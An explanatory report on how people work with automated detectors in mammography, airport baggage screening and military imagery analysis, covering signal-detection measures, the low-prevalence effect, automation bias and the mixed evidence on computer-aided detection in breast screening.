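# What mammography and baggage screening show about people working with automated detection, and how far it applies to military imagery analysts

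## What is a human-machine detection team, and how is it scored?

A human-machine detection team is a person and an automated detector that together produce a decision on whether a target is present, usually in an image. Radiologists in the United States have worked in such teams since 1998, when the Food and Drug Administration approved software that marks suspicious places on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, for a person to judge. At many airports, an explosives detector puts a red frame on the X-ray image of a bag before an officer decides whether to let the bag through. Military forces began using such teams later. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from an American policy institute, dates the most important US effort, Project Maven, to 2017. Drones were producing video faster than analysts could process it, so the Pentagon turned to deep learning, the technique behind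 most current image recognition, to find and label objects in the footage.

Most images in mammography, baggage screening and military imagery analysis contain nothing of interest. Researchers have measured for decades how people who read mammograms or screen baggage cope with this when a machine helps them, but very few such measurements of imagery analysts are public.

### The three jobs

The reader of a screening mammogram, usually a radiologist, looks for signs of cancer in women who mostly feel well. A standard examination has four images, two of each breast, and the signs include masses, specks of calcium, distorted tissue and dense patches in one breast that have no match in the other. Readers have no time limit, but they work quickly. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports that radiologists in Sweden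 took a mean of 21 seconds from seeing the images to deciding whether to flag the examination; an earlier study it cites had found 63. The software in the 2024 study gave every examination a score from 0 to 100 and marked the suspicious area if the score was 10 or more. In Sweden two radiologists read each examination, and a flag from either one sends it to a discussion, where two radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for the further tests that would come before any treatment.

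An airport security officer, or screener, inspects X-ray images of bags for guns, knives, bombs and many lesser items, including self-defence sprays and electric shock devices (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019, *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*). When passenger flow is high, the average inspection takes 3 to 5 seconds, according to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*. European rules require a break of at least ten minutes after about twenty minutes of continuous screening. The machine's red frame shows only where explosive material might be, so it doesn't help a screener find a knife. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, put the hit rate of current explosives detectors at 75–90% and their false alarm rate at 6–20%. If the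 screener calls the bag positive, a colleague swabs it for traces of explosive or opens it by hand, which normally shows whether it contains a prohibited item.

Imagery analysts, who search drone, aircraft or satellite imagery for military or intelligence purposes, have a much more open-ended task. The director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over the image-analysis side of Maven in 2023, told The Cipher Brief that analysts look for departures from what past images have shown when the purpose is warning, and have to tell combatants from non-combatants when it is targeting. An NGA official quoted in Lopez's *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown* thought that analysts may still spend half their time on familiar activity in places where everybody is already looking. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes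 the machine's role as detecting and identifying objects in imagery and video and directing analysts to unusual activity in near real time.

The time an analyst has depends on the mission. Analysts have to read live video as it arrives, but they can take longer over an image for a long-term estimate. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise, and that Army leaders want units to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. That is one target every 3.6 seconds for a whole unit, about the pace of one busy screener. The result of a positive call also varies, from a line in a report to a strike. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* reprints radio traffic from before a mistaken strike in Afghanistan. Analysts in Florida were watching the drone's video, and others relayed each sighting as it came in. The sightings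 included a man near a vehicle who "appears to be holding a weapon", then another weapon on the ground where someone had been praying.

### Ways to divide the work

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues list three uses of AI in breast screening: assisting the radiologist during reading, replacing one of two radiologists as an independent reader, and sorting examinations. Checkpoints and intelligence agencies also let the machine decide alone, and some hospitals and experimenters show the machine's marks only after the person has looked unaided.

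When marks appear during the search, the person sees the image and the machine's output together. Chavaillaz and colleagues distinguish a direct cue, such as a frame around the suspect object, from an indirect cue, which frames the whole bag and signals a target without locating it. A direct cue saves search time but pulls attention to one spot. If the frame is in the wrong place and a target is elsewhere in the image, the alarm is a miscue.

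Holding back the machine's marks makes the person commit to a judgement first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiologists in training graded mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, and then reassessed them with the machine's output. Some changed a grade because the machine had pointed to something they had overlooked, others because they trusted it more than themselves. This method requires a second look at each image, but it leaves a record of what the person thought before the machine had any influence. There is no such record when the marks are shown during the search.

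When a machine serves as second reader, its marks can stay hidden until both readings are complete. The team's results then depend on the rule for combining the readings. Suppose two readers each catch 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 5% of healthy women, and their errors are independent. If a flag from either is enough, the pair catches 96% and wrongly flags nearly 10%. If both must flag, the pair catches 64% and wrongly flags 0.25%. Real pairs catch fewer extra cancers than this under the first rule, because the cancers that one reader finds hard tend to be hard for the other too. The Swedish consensus discussion is meant to keep most of the extra cancers without recalling all the extra healthy women.

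Sorting happens before anyone looks at the images. *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*, a RAND Corporation study by Cordova, Millard and colleagues (2013), recommended it for military video, with software steering analysts to the significant frames. If the software ranks a frame low, an analyst may never see it, and the team then misses any target it contains. Sorting also means that a larger share of the images people see contain targets than in the original stream.

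If every bag that sets off a checkpoint's explosives alarm goes straight to secondary search, and the screener cannot clear it, the machine is deciding alone. Huegli and colleagues call this automated decision, as opposed to on-screen alarm resolution, where the screener judges whether the alarm is right. In June 2025 Breaking Defense reported that NGA was doing something similar with finished intelligence products, sending them out under the label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) without human involvement in their dissemination.

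### The measures

Each decision about an image has one of four outcomes. If a target is present, a positive call is a hit and a negative call is a miss. If there is no target, a positive call is a false alarm and a negative call is a correct rejection. Three ratios follow:

- Sensitivity, or hit rate: H = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
- Specificity = correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + false alarms). The false alarm rate F is one minus this.
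- Positive predictive value (PPV) = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless images that are wrongly flagged. It is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which is one minus the PPV and can be very high even when the false alarm rate is low.

Accuracy, the percentage of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure of performance. The simulated explosives detector in the experiment by Huegli and colleagues was right on 91% of images, but a detector that never gave an alarm would have been right on 88%, because only 64 of the 534 test images contained a bomb. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) recommends PPV and a measure called d′ (d-prime) instead.

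The idea behind d′ comes from signal detection theory, which Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, set out for baggage screening. Every image gives the observer some amount of evidence for a target. Over many images without targets, the evidence forms a bell curve. Images with targets form a second bell curve, higher up the scale, and the two overlap. The observer sets a threshold, the criterion, and says yes to anything above it. A lower (more liberal) criterion brings more hits and more false alarms together, so a high hit rate alone shows nothing about skill. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is what d′ measures:

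d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve (the inverse of its cumulative distribution), so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The criterion has its own formula:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A c of zero is neutral, and a positive c means a bias toward answering no. A detector with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9, and a c of 0.18. With a more liberal setting, the same detector might catch 98% of targets and raise false alarms on 19% of harmless images, with the same d′.

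The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all such settings at once by plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the criterion moves from one extreme to the other. Guessing gives a straight diagonal, and a better observer's curve bows further towards the top left corner. The area under the curve (AUC) runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen image with a target gives more evidence of a target than a randomly chosen image without one. If both bell curves have the same spread, the AUC is Φ(d′ ÷ √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the detector with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate, the AUC is 0.98.

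For people searching X-ray images the two spreads appear to differ, probably because some targets are much harder to see than others. Sterchi and colleagues showed what goes wrong. When they told 31 screeners to be readier to say yes, d′ fell, as if the instruction had made them worse at their job. An alternative that allows for unequal spreads stayed constant:

d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

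The slope s is the spread of the evidence when no target is present divided by the spread when one is. A value of 0.6 fitted the first experiment, and confidence ratings from 124 screeners in a second gave 0.5. These values are a reason to be wary of any study that reports a modest change in d′ alongside a large change in how often people said yes.

These measures can be applied to the machine alone, the person alone or the two together, and a proper assessment of a team needs all three. Two more measures describe how the person uses the machine. Compliance is the share of machine alarms on which the person also reports a target. Reliance is the share of images without an alarm on which the person also reports nothing. Whether high compliance or reliance is good depends on how often the machine is right. Scoring also needs to account for location. If the experimenter counts only yes and no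 answers, someone who says "target present" because the machine cued the wrong place scores a hit despite missing the real target. Chavaillaz and colleagues guarded against this by having participants click on the suspect object before they could reject a bag.

### What happens when targets are rare

Prevalence is the share of all inspected images that contain a target. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on it by definition, but PPV does. With p for prevalence:

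PPV = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

The table applies this to 100,000 images and the detector that catches 90% of targets with a 5% false alarm rate.

| | One image in 1,000 holds a target | 24% of images hold a target |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a target | 100 | 24,000 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 21,600 |
| Images without a target | 99,900 | 76,000 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 3,800 |
| PPV | 90 ÷ 5,085 = 1.8% | 21,600 ÷ 25,400 = 85% |

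The machine is the same in both columns. At one target in 1,000, the person who checks its alarms finds a target in about one of every 56, while in the other column nearly every alarm is worth acting on. To raise the PPV to 50% at one target in 1,000, with the same hit rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%.

Prevalence in real screening is close to that in the table's left-hand column or far below it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America. According to Sandia National Laboratories, 0.0005% of the bags that the US Transportation Security Administration screened in 2018 contained guns. At that rate, the detector in the table would give about 11,000 false alarms for each gun it found. The 24% is the prevalence in the test that Huegli and colleagues gave to screeners, and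 many laboratory studies use 50%. In one of these, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, an alarm system with a d′ of 2.6 had a PPV of 90%, which would fall to 0.9% at a prevalence of one in 1,000.

A laboratory test can thus measure sensitivity correctly and still give a misleading picture of how people perform at work. Participants learn within a few dozen trials that the alarm is usually right and act on that, while people who use the same machine at work learn that it is nearly always wrong. Realistic prevalence is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, because a test with 100 targets at a prevalence of one in 1,000 would need 100,000 images.

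Even without a machine, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. The leading explanation is that observers demand more evidence before they call something a target and give up the search sooner. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift of criterion towards "no target" (1.8 standard deviations) and no reliable change in d′. The shift was greater when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, which seldom happens at work, so laboratory studies with such feedback may exaggerate the effect. Small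 studies also tended to report bigger shifts, a common sign that weaker results have gone unpublished, though the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt.

The best evidence that low prevalence affects experts at work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital practice, slowly enough to keep prevalence near 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, at 50% prevalence, they missed 12%. False positives rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates give a d′ of roughly 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a change of criterion may not fully explain the result. The laboratory readers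 also knew that no patient was waiting for the result, though that would presumably make them less careful.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found a similar gap with 758 mammograms, half of them from women who developed cancer within two years. In routine screening, the original radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and correctly cleared 98% of the others. Radiologists who read the same images as a set, without AI, recalled 81% and cleared only 67%. We cannot attribute the gap to prevalence alone, because the second group were different radiologists and had no earlier images or patient histories to consult. The study also shows how much PPV depends on prevalence. Of the women in this set whom the original radiologists had recalled, 97% had cancer. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a population with four cancers per 1,000 women, the figure would be about 13%.

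Automation bias, first described by aviation researchers, means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. The person accepts a false mark, or misses a target because the machine did not mark it. In an experiment reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested BI-RADS categories that supposedly came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The suggestions were fake, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so a working product might cause a larger or smaller drop. Agreeing with a wrong machine does not prove bias, because both can get a hard image wrong. It is bias only if the person would have judged the image correctly without help. The opposite error is rejecting advice that deserves consideration, which five radiology societies call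 algorithmic aversion in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024). A low rate of compliance does not prove aversion. Where the PPV is 1.8%, about 98 alarms in 100 are false, so a person who dismisses that many may be acting sensibly.

### Where the right answers come from

All these measures require knowing whether a target was present. This is easier to establish for positive calls, because someone usually follows them up. Nobody normally checks an image that both the person and the machine have cleared, and without such checks it is impossible to count misses or calculate sensitivity.

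Breast screening programmes use cancer registries to find the cancers that screening missed. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues linked each mammogram to a regional registry of diagnoses confirmed by pathologists, and counted a woman as having cancer if she was diagnosed within two years. A missed tumour that grows will usually appear as an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed between screening rounds after an examination that did not detect it. The length of follow-up is somewhat arbitrary, and a longer period lowers the measured sensitivity because it adds cancers to the denominator.

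By contrast, when a screener misses a knife, usually no one finds out. Airports therefore test screeners on cases where the right answer is known in advance. In a covert test, a tester tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts recorded images of threats into the X-ray images that screeners are inspecting and records whether they find the threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out that real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback on their performance.

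Military imagery seldom offers either kind of check. In 2013, Cordova and colleagues asked for standard metrics and test data with known answers. NGA states that Maven has improved its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no figures. Outcomes in the field are even harder to score. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. A third, who lost an arm, said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review. Maven was correct that there was a vehicle, but whether it had detected an enemy is still disputed. The number of strikes in Iraq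 and Syria in which Maven's algorithms played a part is classified.

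## Did computer-aided detection improve mammography in routine practice?

CAD came to be used on most screening mammograms in the United States, but the share of cancers that readers found did not clearly rise. In the largest studies of everyday practice, radiologists had about the same sensitivity with and without CAD, and in the earlier of these studies they also raised more false alarms with it. Researchers reported more favourable results when they compared readings of the same mammogram with and without CAD, or compared one reader using CAD with a pair of readers. They disagreed for more than a decade about which comparison to trust.

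### From approval to routine use

When the Food and Drug Administration approved CAD in 1998, the evidence came mainly from test sets, which are collections of mammograms chosen by researchers who know which ones contain cancer. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, point out that the early studies measured how often the software marked the cancers, and that high scores did not lead to more cancers found in clinics. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of imaging methods, cites a 2000 study in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and CAD could have cut those misses by 77%. That would have raised sensitivity from 79% to about 95%, but only if the radiologists had acted on every mark that fell on a missed cancer.

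Radiologists would have had to pick out the correct marks from many false ones. Group Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) reports about three false marks per examination. The regulator therefore required radiologists to interpret the mammogram before looking at the marks, and not to drop a finding because the software had left it unmarked.

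In 2001, radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. At about that time, Congress required Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, to cover CAD, and in 2002 the agency that runs Medicare raised the payment. By 2008, radiologists used CAD on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. In the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammography records to cancer registries, 83% of screening mammograms were digital and read with CAD by 2012. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost more than $400 million a year, with Medicare paying roughly $7 an examination and many private insurers over $20. Facilities received the same fee whether or not CAD's marks had helped anyone.

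### Two decisions on the same mammogram

In 2001 Freer and Ulissey published one of the early tests of CAD in a working clinic, covering 12,860 women screened over a year. For each woman, the radiologist recorded a decision without CAD, then looked at CAD's marks and recorded another. This design, called sequential reading, makes each woman her own control, so differences between patients or radiologists cannot distort the result.

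The unaided readings found 41 cancers, and the marks led to eight more, an increase of 19.5%. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, which is about 150 extra women. That is about 19 recalls for each extra cancer, similar to the roughly 20 per cancer for unaided reading. The proportion of biopsies that found cancer stayed at 38%. The radiologists had to reject 97.4% of the marks to get this result.

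These were the most persuasive figures in CAD's favour, but they rest on only eight cancers. The study design also favours CAD in two ways, though nobody knows by how much. Radiologists made their second decision after both seeing the marks and looking at the image again, so they might have found some of the eight on a second look without any software. They may also search a little less thoroughly the first time when they know that help is coming, which would make CAD seem more useful than it is.

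Finding more cancers with CAD does not by itself show that readers have improved. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a test in which 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that had passed as negative, 31 of them from women who later developed interval cancers. The readers identified 42.1% of the cancers with CAD and 32.2% without it. They also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women with CAD and 16.9% without it. The software had marked 82% of the mammograms without cancer. Calculated from these rates, d′, a measure of how well readers distinguish cancer from its absence, was 0.51 with CAD and 0.50 without it. The readers had become more willing to recall women, and a simple instruction to recall more might have had much the same effect.

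### Facilities that adopted CAD

The first large study of CAD in ordinary American practice appeared in April 2007. *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) reported the results and the angry reaction to them. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues collected 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002, linked them to cancer registries, and counted 2,351 women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening. Seven of the facilities began using CAD during the study, and all seven used ImageChecker. The table compares those seven facilities before and after they adopted CAD.

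| | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The drop in specificity and the 19.7% rise in biopsies were very unlikely to be due to chance. The change in sensitivity was not statistically significant, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 women hardly changed. Fenton's group estimated that CAD led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer detected, compared with 19 recalls per additional cancer in Freer and Ulissey's clinic.

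The study measured false alarms much better than missed cancers. Only 31,186 of the mammograms (7%) and 156 of the women with cancer came from the period with CAD. The 95% confidence interval with CAD was 77% to 89% for sensitivity and 3.5 to almost 5 per 1,000 for the cancer detection rate. The top of the second range is 20% above the rate before CAD, so the 2007 data could not rule out a gain as large as Freer and Ulissey's. Fenton's group calculated that a proper test of sensitivity would require about 750,000 mammograms.

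The study's most damaging result for CAD was the area under the ROC curve, 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without, which implies that radiologists using CAD were worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The before-and-after figures from the seven facilities that adopted CAD do not show this. There, d′ was 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 with it, while the criterion c fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so radiologists again judged mammograms abnormal more often but were about as good at telling cancer from healthy tissue as before. The ROC comparison drew on all 43 facilities, including 36 that never used CAD. Those 36 had older patients with denser breasts and more experienced radiologists. The ROC result depends on how well the statistical model adjusted for such differences, so it is less certain than the rise in false alarms.

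Fenton's group repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), using more than 1.6 million film mammograms taken from 684,956 women in seven states between 1998 and 2006. Of the 90 facilities, 25 had adopted CAD. The group reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a result with and without CAD, so 1 means no difference. The ratio for specificity was 0.87, with a narrow confidence interval. If specificity were 90% without CAD, it would be about 88.7% with it, a smaller loss than in 2007 but a clear one. The ratio for sensitivity was 1.06, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.33. If sensitivity were 80% without CAD, it could be anywhere from 77% to 84% with it.

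### One reader with CAD, or two readers

In Britain, two people normally read each screening mammogram, so the practical question was whether CAD could replace one of them. Gilbert and colleagues tested this in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a trial with 31,057 women at three English centres. They randomly assigned the women to double reading, one reader with CAD, or both methods, in the ratio 1:1:28. Nearly all the women were in the third group, so the main comparison was between two ways of reading the same images.

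Double reading found 199 cancers and a single reader with CAD found 198. Recall rates were 3.4% with double reading and 3.9% with CAD, a small but statistically significant difference equal to about 140 more women recalled with CAD. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review, reports that both methods found 170 of the 227 cancers. Double reading alone found another 29, and the single reader with CAD alone found the other 28.

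The trial's sensitivities of 87.7% and 87.2% are higher than they would be with a year of registry follow-up like Fenton's, because the denominator of 227 includes only cancers that at least one of the methods detected at screening. The comparison between the methods is still fair. But the trial had no group with a single unaided reader, so it could not measure what CAD itself contributed. Gilbert's group relied instead on earlier evidence that two readers find more small cancers than one. Yee (2008), in *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*, quotes their conclusion that where one reader is the norm, CAD has the potential to raise detection to the level of two. That inference is reasonable, but one reader was the norm at the American facilities in Fenton's studies, and detection there did not rise with CAD.

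The studies also differed in how readily readers recalled women. English readers recalled fewer than 4% of women, and about one recall in five led to a cancer diagnosis. Fenton's seven facilities recalled 13% with CAD, and about one recall in 31 led to a diagnosis. CAD marks may be more useful to readers who dismiss most borderline findings than to those who already follow them up, but none of these studies tested that.

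Gromet (2008), in *Comparison of Computer-Aided Detection to Double Reading of Screening Mammograms*, provided the main American evidence in favor of CAD. Gromet's practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, used double reading until 2003, then switched to one reader with CAD. The same nine radiologists read 112,413 examinations in the first period and 118,808 in the second. Yee (2008), in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, reports that the first of the two readers had a sensitivity of 81.4%, the second reader raised it to 88%, and a single reader with CAD reached 90.4%. Yee also gives recall rates of 10.2% for the first reader alone, 11.9% for the pair, and 10.6% for a single reader with CAD.

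The nine-point gain in sensitivity over the first reader is weaker support for CAD than it seems, because the rate of cancers found was only 2% higher, at 4.20 per 1,000 women with CAD compared with 4.12 for the first reader alone. Sensitivity rose mostly because there were fewer known cancers in the denominator. Dividing the detection rates by the sensitivities gives about 5.06 known cancers per 1,000 women in the double-reading period and about 4.65 in the CAD period.

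Part of the reason is how Gromet scored the first reader. A cancer that only the second reader caught counted as a miss for the first. Once CAD had replaced the second reader, such misses were counted only if the cancer surfaced within the follow-up period. If the second reader's extra finds were left out, the first reader's sensitivity would have been as high as 87%, and the gain from CAD over one unaided reader would have been about three points instead of nine. The practice found fewer cancers per 1,000 women with CAD than with double reading, 4.20 against 4.46, even though its sensitivity was nominally higher. Women in the second period may have had fewer cancers left to find, since two readers had been checking their mammograms for years.

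The table sets these studies side by side. All rates are per 1,000 women or examinations.

| Study | Design | Compared with | Cancers found, comparison → CAD | Recalls, comparison → CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freer and Ulissey | Sequential reading | One unaided reader | 3.2 → 3.8 | 65 → 77 |
| Fenton and colleagues, 2007 | Before and after | Practice before CAD | 4.15 → 4.20 | 101 → 132 |
| Gromet | Before and after | First of two readers | 4.12 → 4.20 | 102 → 106 |
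| Gromet | Before and after | Two readers | 4.46 → 4.20 | 119 → 106 |
| Gilbert and colleagues | Same images read both ways | Two readers | 7.06 → 7.02 | 34 → 39 |

Only sequential reading produced a substantial increase in cancers found. Matching the performance of two readers counted as success for CAD because it was cheaper than a second radiologist, but matching one reader meant that the facility had paid for software and gained nothing. Much of the public dispute between supporters and critics came from overlooking this difference. Lehman and colleagues also cite a 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies, which found that CAD significantly increased recalls compared with unaided reading but did not significantly increase the number of cancers found.

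### The objections, and the study of 2015

CAD's defenders objected that few facilities in the 2007 study had adopted the software, that the women at the other facilities were at higher risk, and that different radiologists had read the mammograms with and without CAD. They also said that the software was old and that the radiologists who used it were still learning. By Yee's account, those radiologists had read a mean of 821 examinations with CAD, compared with 13,201 for Gromet's nine radiologists. Some of the critics had an interest in the outcome, such as Andy Smith of Hologic, the company that owned ImageChecker's maker, but that doesn't make their objections wrong.

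Fenton replied to the point about learning that the seven facilities had used CAD for 18 months on average, and that a learning period that long would matter in itself. Leaving out the first three months made no important difference to the results, and there was no sign that the effects wore off with time.

The 2011 study met similar resistance. In Yee's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, objected that the data were too old to represent current technology. Bonnie Rush, a consultant, pointed out that all the mammograms were on film. Film has to be scanned before CAD can analyse it, and scanning can add noise to the image. Rush also suspected that some radiologists looked at the marks before the images, contrary to the instructions.

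Lehman and colleagues designed their study to address several of these complaints. They analyzed 625,625 digital screening examinations of 323,973 women from 2003 to 2009. The 271 radiologists, at 66 facilities, used CAD for 495,818 of the examinations. Registries recorded 3,159 breast cancers within a year of screening. The CAD group had 2,520 of them, 16 times the number in the CAD period of the 2007 study.

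Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. They recalled 8.7% of women with CAD and 9.1% without it. The extra false alarms of the earlier studies had therefore gone, perhaps because radiologists had become used to dismissing CAD's marks. CAD made no difference to accuracy in any age group or in women with dense breasts, where help would have been most useful. In an ROC analysis, however, accuracy was higher without CAD, with a partial area under the curve of 0.88 against 0.84.

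This answered the objections about film and small numbers. It also answered the one about learning fairly well, because the results were the same when Lehman's group excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD. To address the objection about different radiologists, they separately analyzed 107 who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. These radiologists caught 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.53, so the odds of catching a cancer were roughly half as high when they used the software.

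If that result is right, CAD caused harm by making the same radiologists miss more cancers than they did without it. Lehman suspected that they had come to depend on the marks and passed over suspicious areas that had none. But Lehman advised caution because this was a subgroup analysis, and there are other reasons to be cautious. The confidence interval ran from 0.29 to 0.97, so it only just excluded no effect. Half of the 107 radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their examinations, and the comparison included only 45,990 examinations without CAD, with perhaps 200 cancers among them. The radiologists typically worked with CAD at one site and without it at another, so the sites may have differed in other ways. They may also have used CAD more for difficult mammograms. The finding justifies concern about over-reliance, but it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, which shows that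 CAD made little difference.

Three objections to the study by Lehman's group remained. The groups of women were similar in age and family history but not in ethnicity: non-Hispanic white women had 83% of the examinations with CAD and 49% of those without. Lehman's group adjusted for this but could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded. 2 Minute Medicine's *Computer aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography* adds that Lehman's group did not assess which software each facility had used. The most recent data were already six years old when the study was published. Ferris Hall, a Boston radiologist who wrote an editorial on the 2007 study, had warned that larger studies might quickly become outdated as new technology emerged.

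No one recorded whether radiologists had followed the prescribed order of reading, either. Fenton's group thought that less strict use in practice might explain why their results differed from those of trials, according to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication. That would make the software less responsible for the poor results, but it would not justify paying for it, because insurers were paying for CAD as radiologists actually used it. Fenton argued in an editorial published with the 2015 study that Medicare should stop covering CAD (Imaging Technology News, 2015).

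### Which measure would show a benefit?

Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, objected that comparing sensitivity between separate groups of women conceals much of CAD's benefit. This is because a missed cancer that is not found until the next screening round, after the usual year of follow-up, counts as a correct negative.

Levman gives the example of a centre that catches 800 cancers a year, while 200 other women are diagnosed after a negative mammogram. Its measured sensitivity is 800 ÷ 1,000, or 80%. The centre then introduces CAD and finds 100 more cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected until the next screening round. Measured sensitivity becomes 900 ÷ 1,100, or 81.8%, a rise of less than two points, although the centre is finding 12.5% more cancers. If the original count had included those 100 cancers, sensitivity before CAD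 would have been 800 ÷ 1,100, or 72.7%.

The reasoning is correct, and it applies to both of Fenton's studies and to the one by Lehman and colleagues, which appeared after Levman's paper. Sequential reading avoids the problem because both decisions concern the same mammogram. But the bias can only make a gain in sensitivity look smaller. In Levman's example, measured sensitivity rises however many extra cancers CAD finds, so the example cannot account for the lower sensitivity among Lehman's 107 radiologists. The bias also does not affect the number of cancers found, which rises by an eighth in the example but did not change in the large American studies.

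*Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011) reports a conference talk by Robert Nishikawa, a medical physicist at the University of Chicago, who said that nobody should use CAD in the hope of a higher detection rate, because at most it can find cancers at an earlier stage. A more sensitive method finds extra cancers when it first comes into use. After that, fewer remain to be found, and the detection rate falls back towards the rate at which new cancers arise. Levman therefore recommended counting cancers only in the first year or screening round. Several of the facilities in Lehman's study had presumably passed that point, so their flat detection rate is weaker evidence against CAD than it seems.

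If CAD was bringing diagnoses forward, the cancers should have been smaller and at an earlier stage, and fewer should have surfaced between screening rounds (interval cancers). Neither Levman's objection nor Nishikawa's applies to these measures. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) reports that in Fenton's second study, the odds that an invasive cancer was at stage I, the earliest, were no better with CAD (odds ratio 0.97), and neither were the odds that it measured 15 millimetres or less (0.92). In Lehman's study there were 0.76 interval cancers per 1,000 examinations with CAD and 0.62 without. That difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what earlier diagnosis would produce.

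The only kind of cancer that radiologists found more often with CAD was ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts. It often shows up as specks of calcium, which the software was good at marking. At Fenton's seven facilities, the share of cancers that were DCIS rose from 28.1% to 37.4%. In Lehman's study, radiologists found 1.2 cases of DCIS per 1,000 examinations with CAD and 0.9 without, a statistically significant difference. Health Imaging reported that a third study by Fenton's group, of Medicare patients, associated CAD with more DCIS and earlier-stage invasive cancer, but also with more follow-up testing. The finding on stage conflicts with the 2011 result and is the best evidence from routine practice that CAD did some good.

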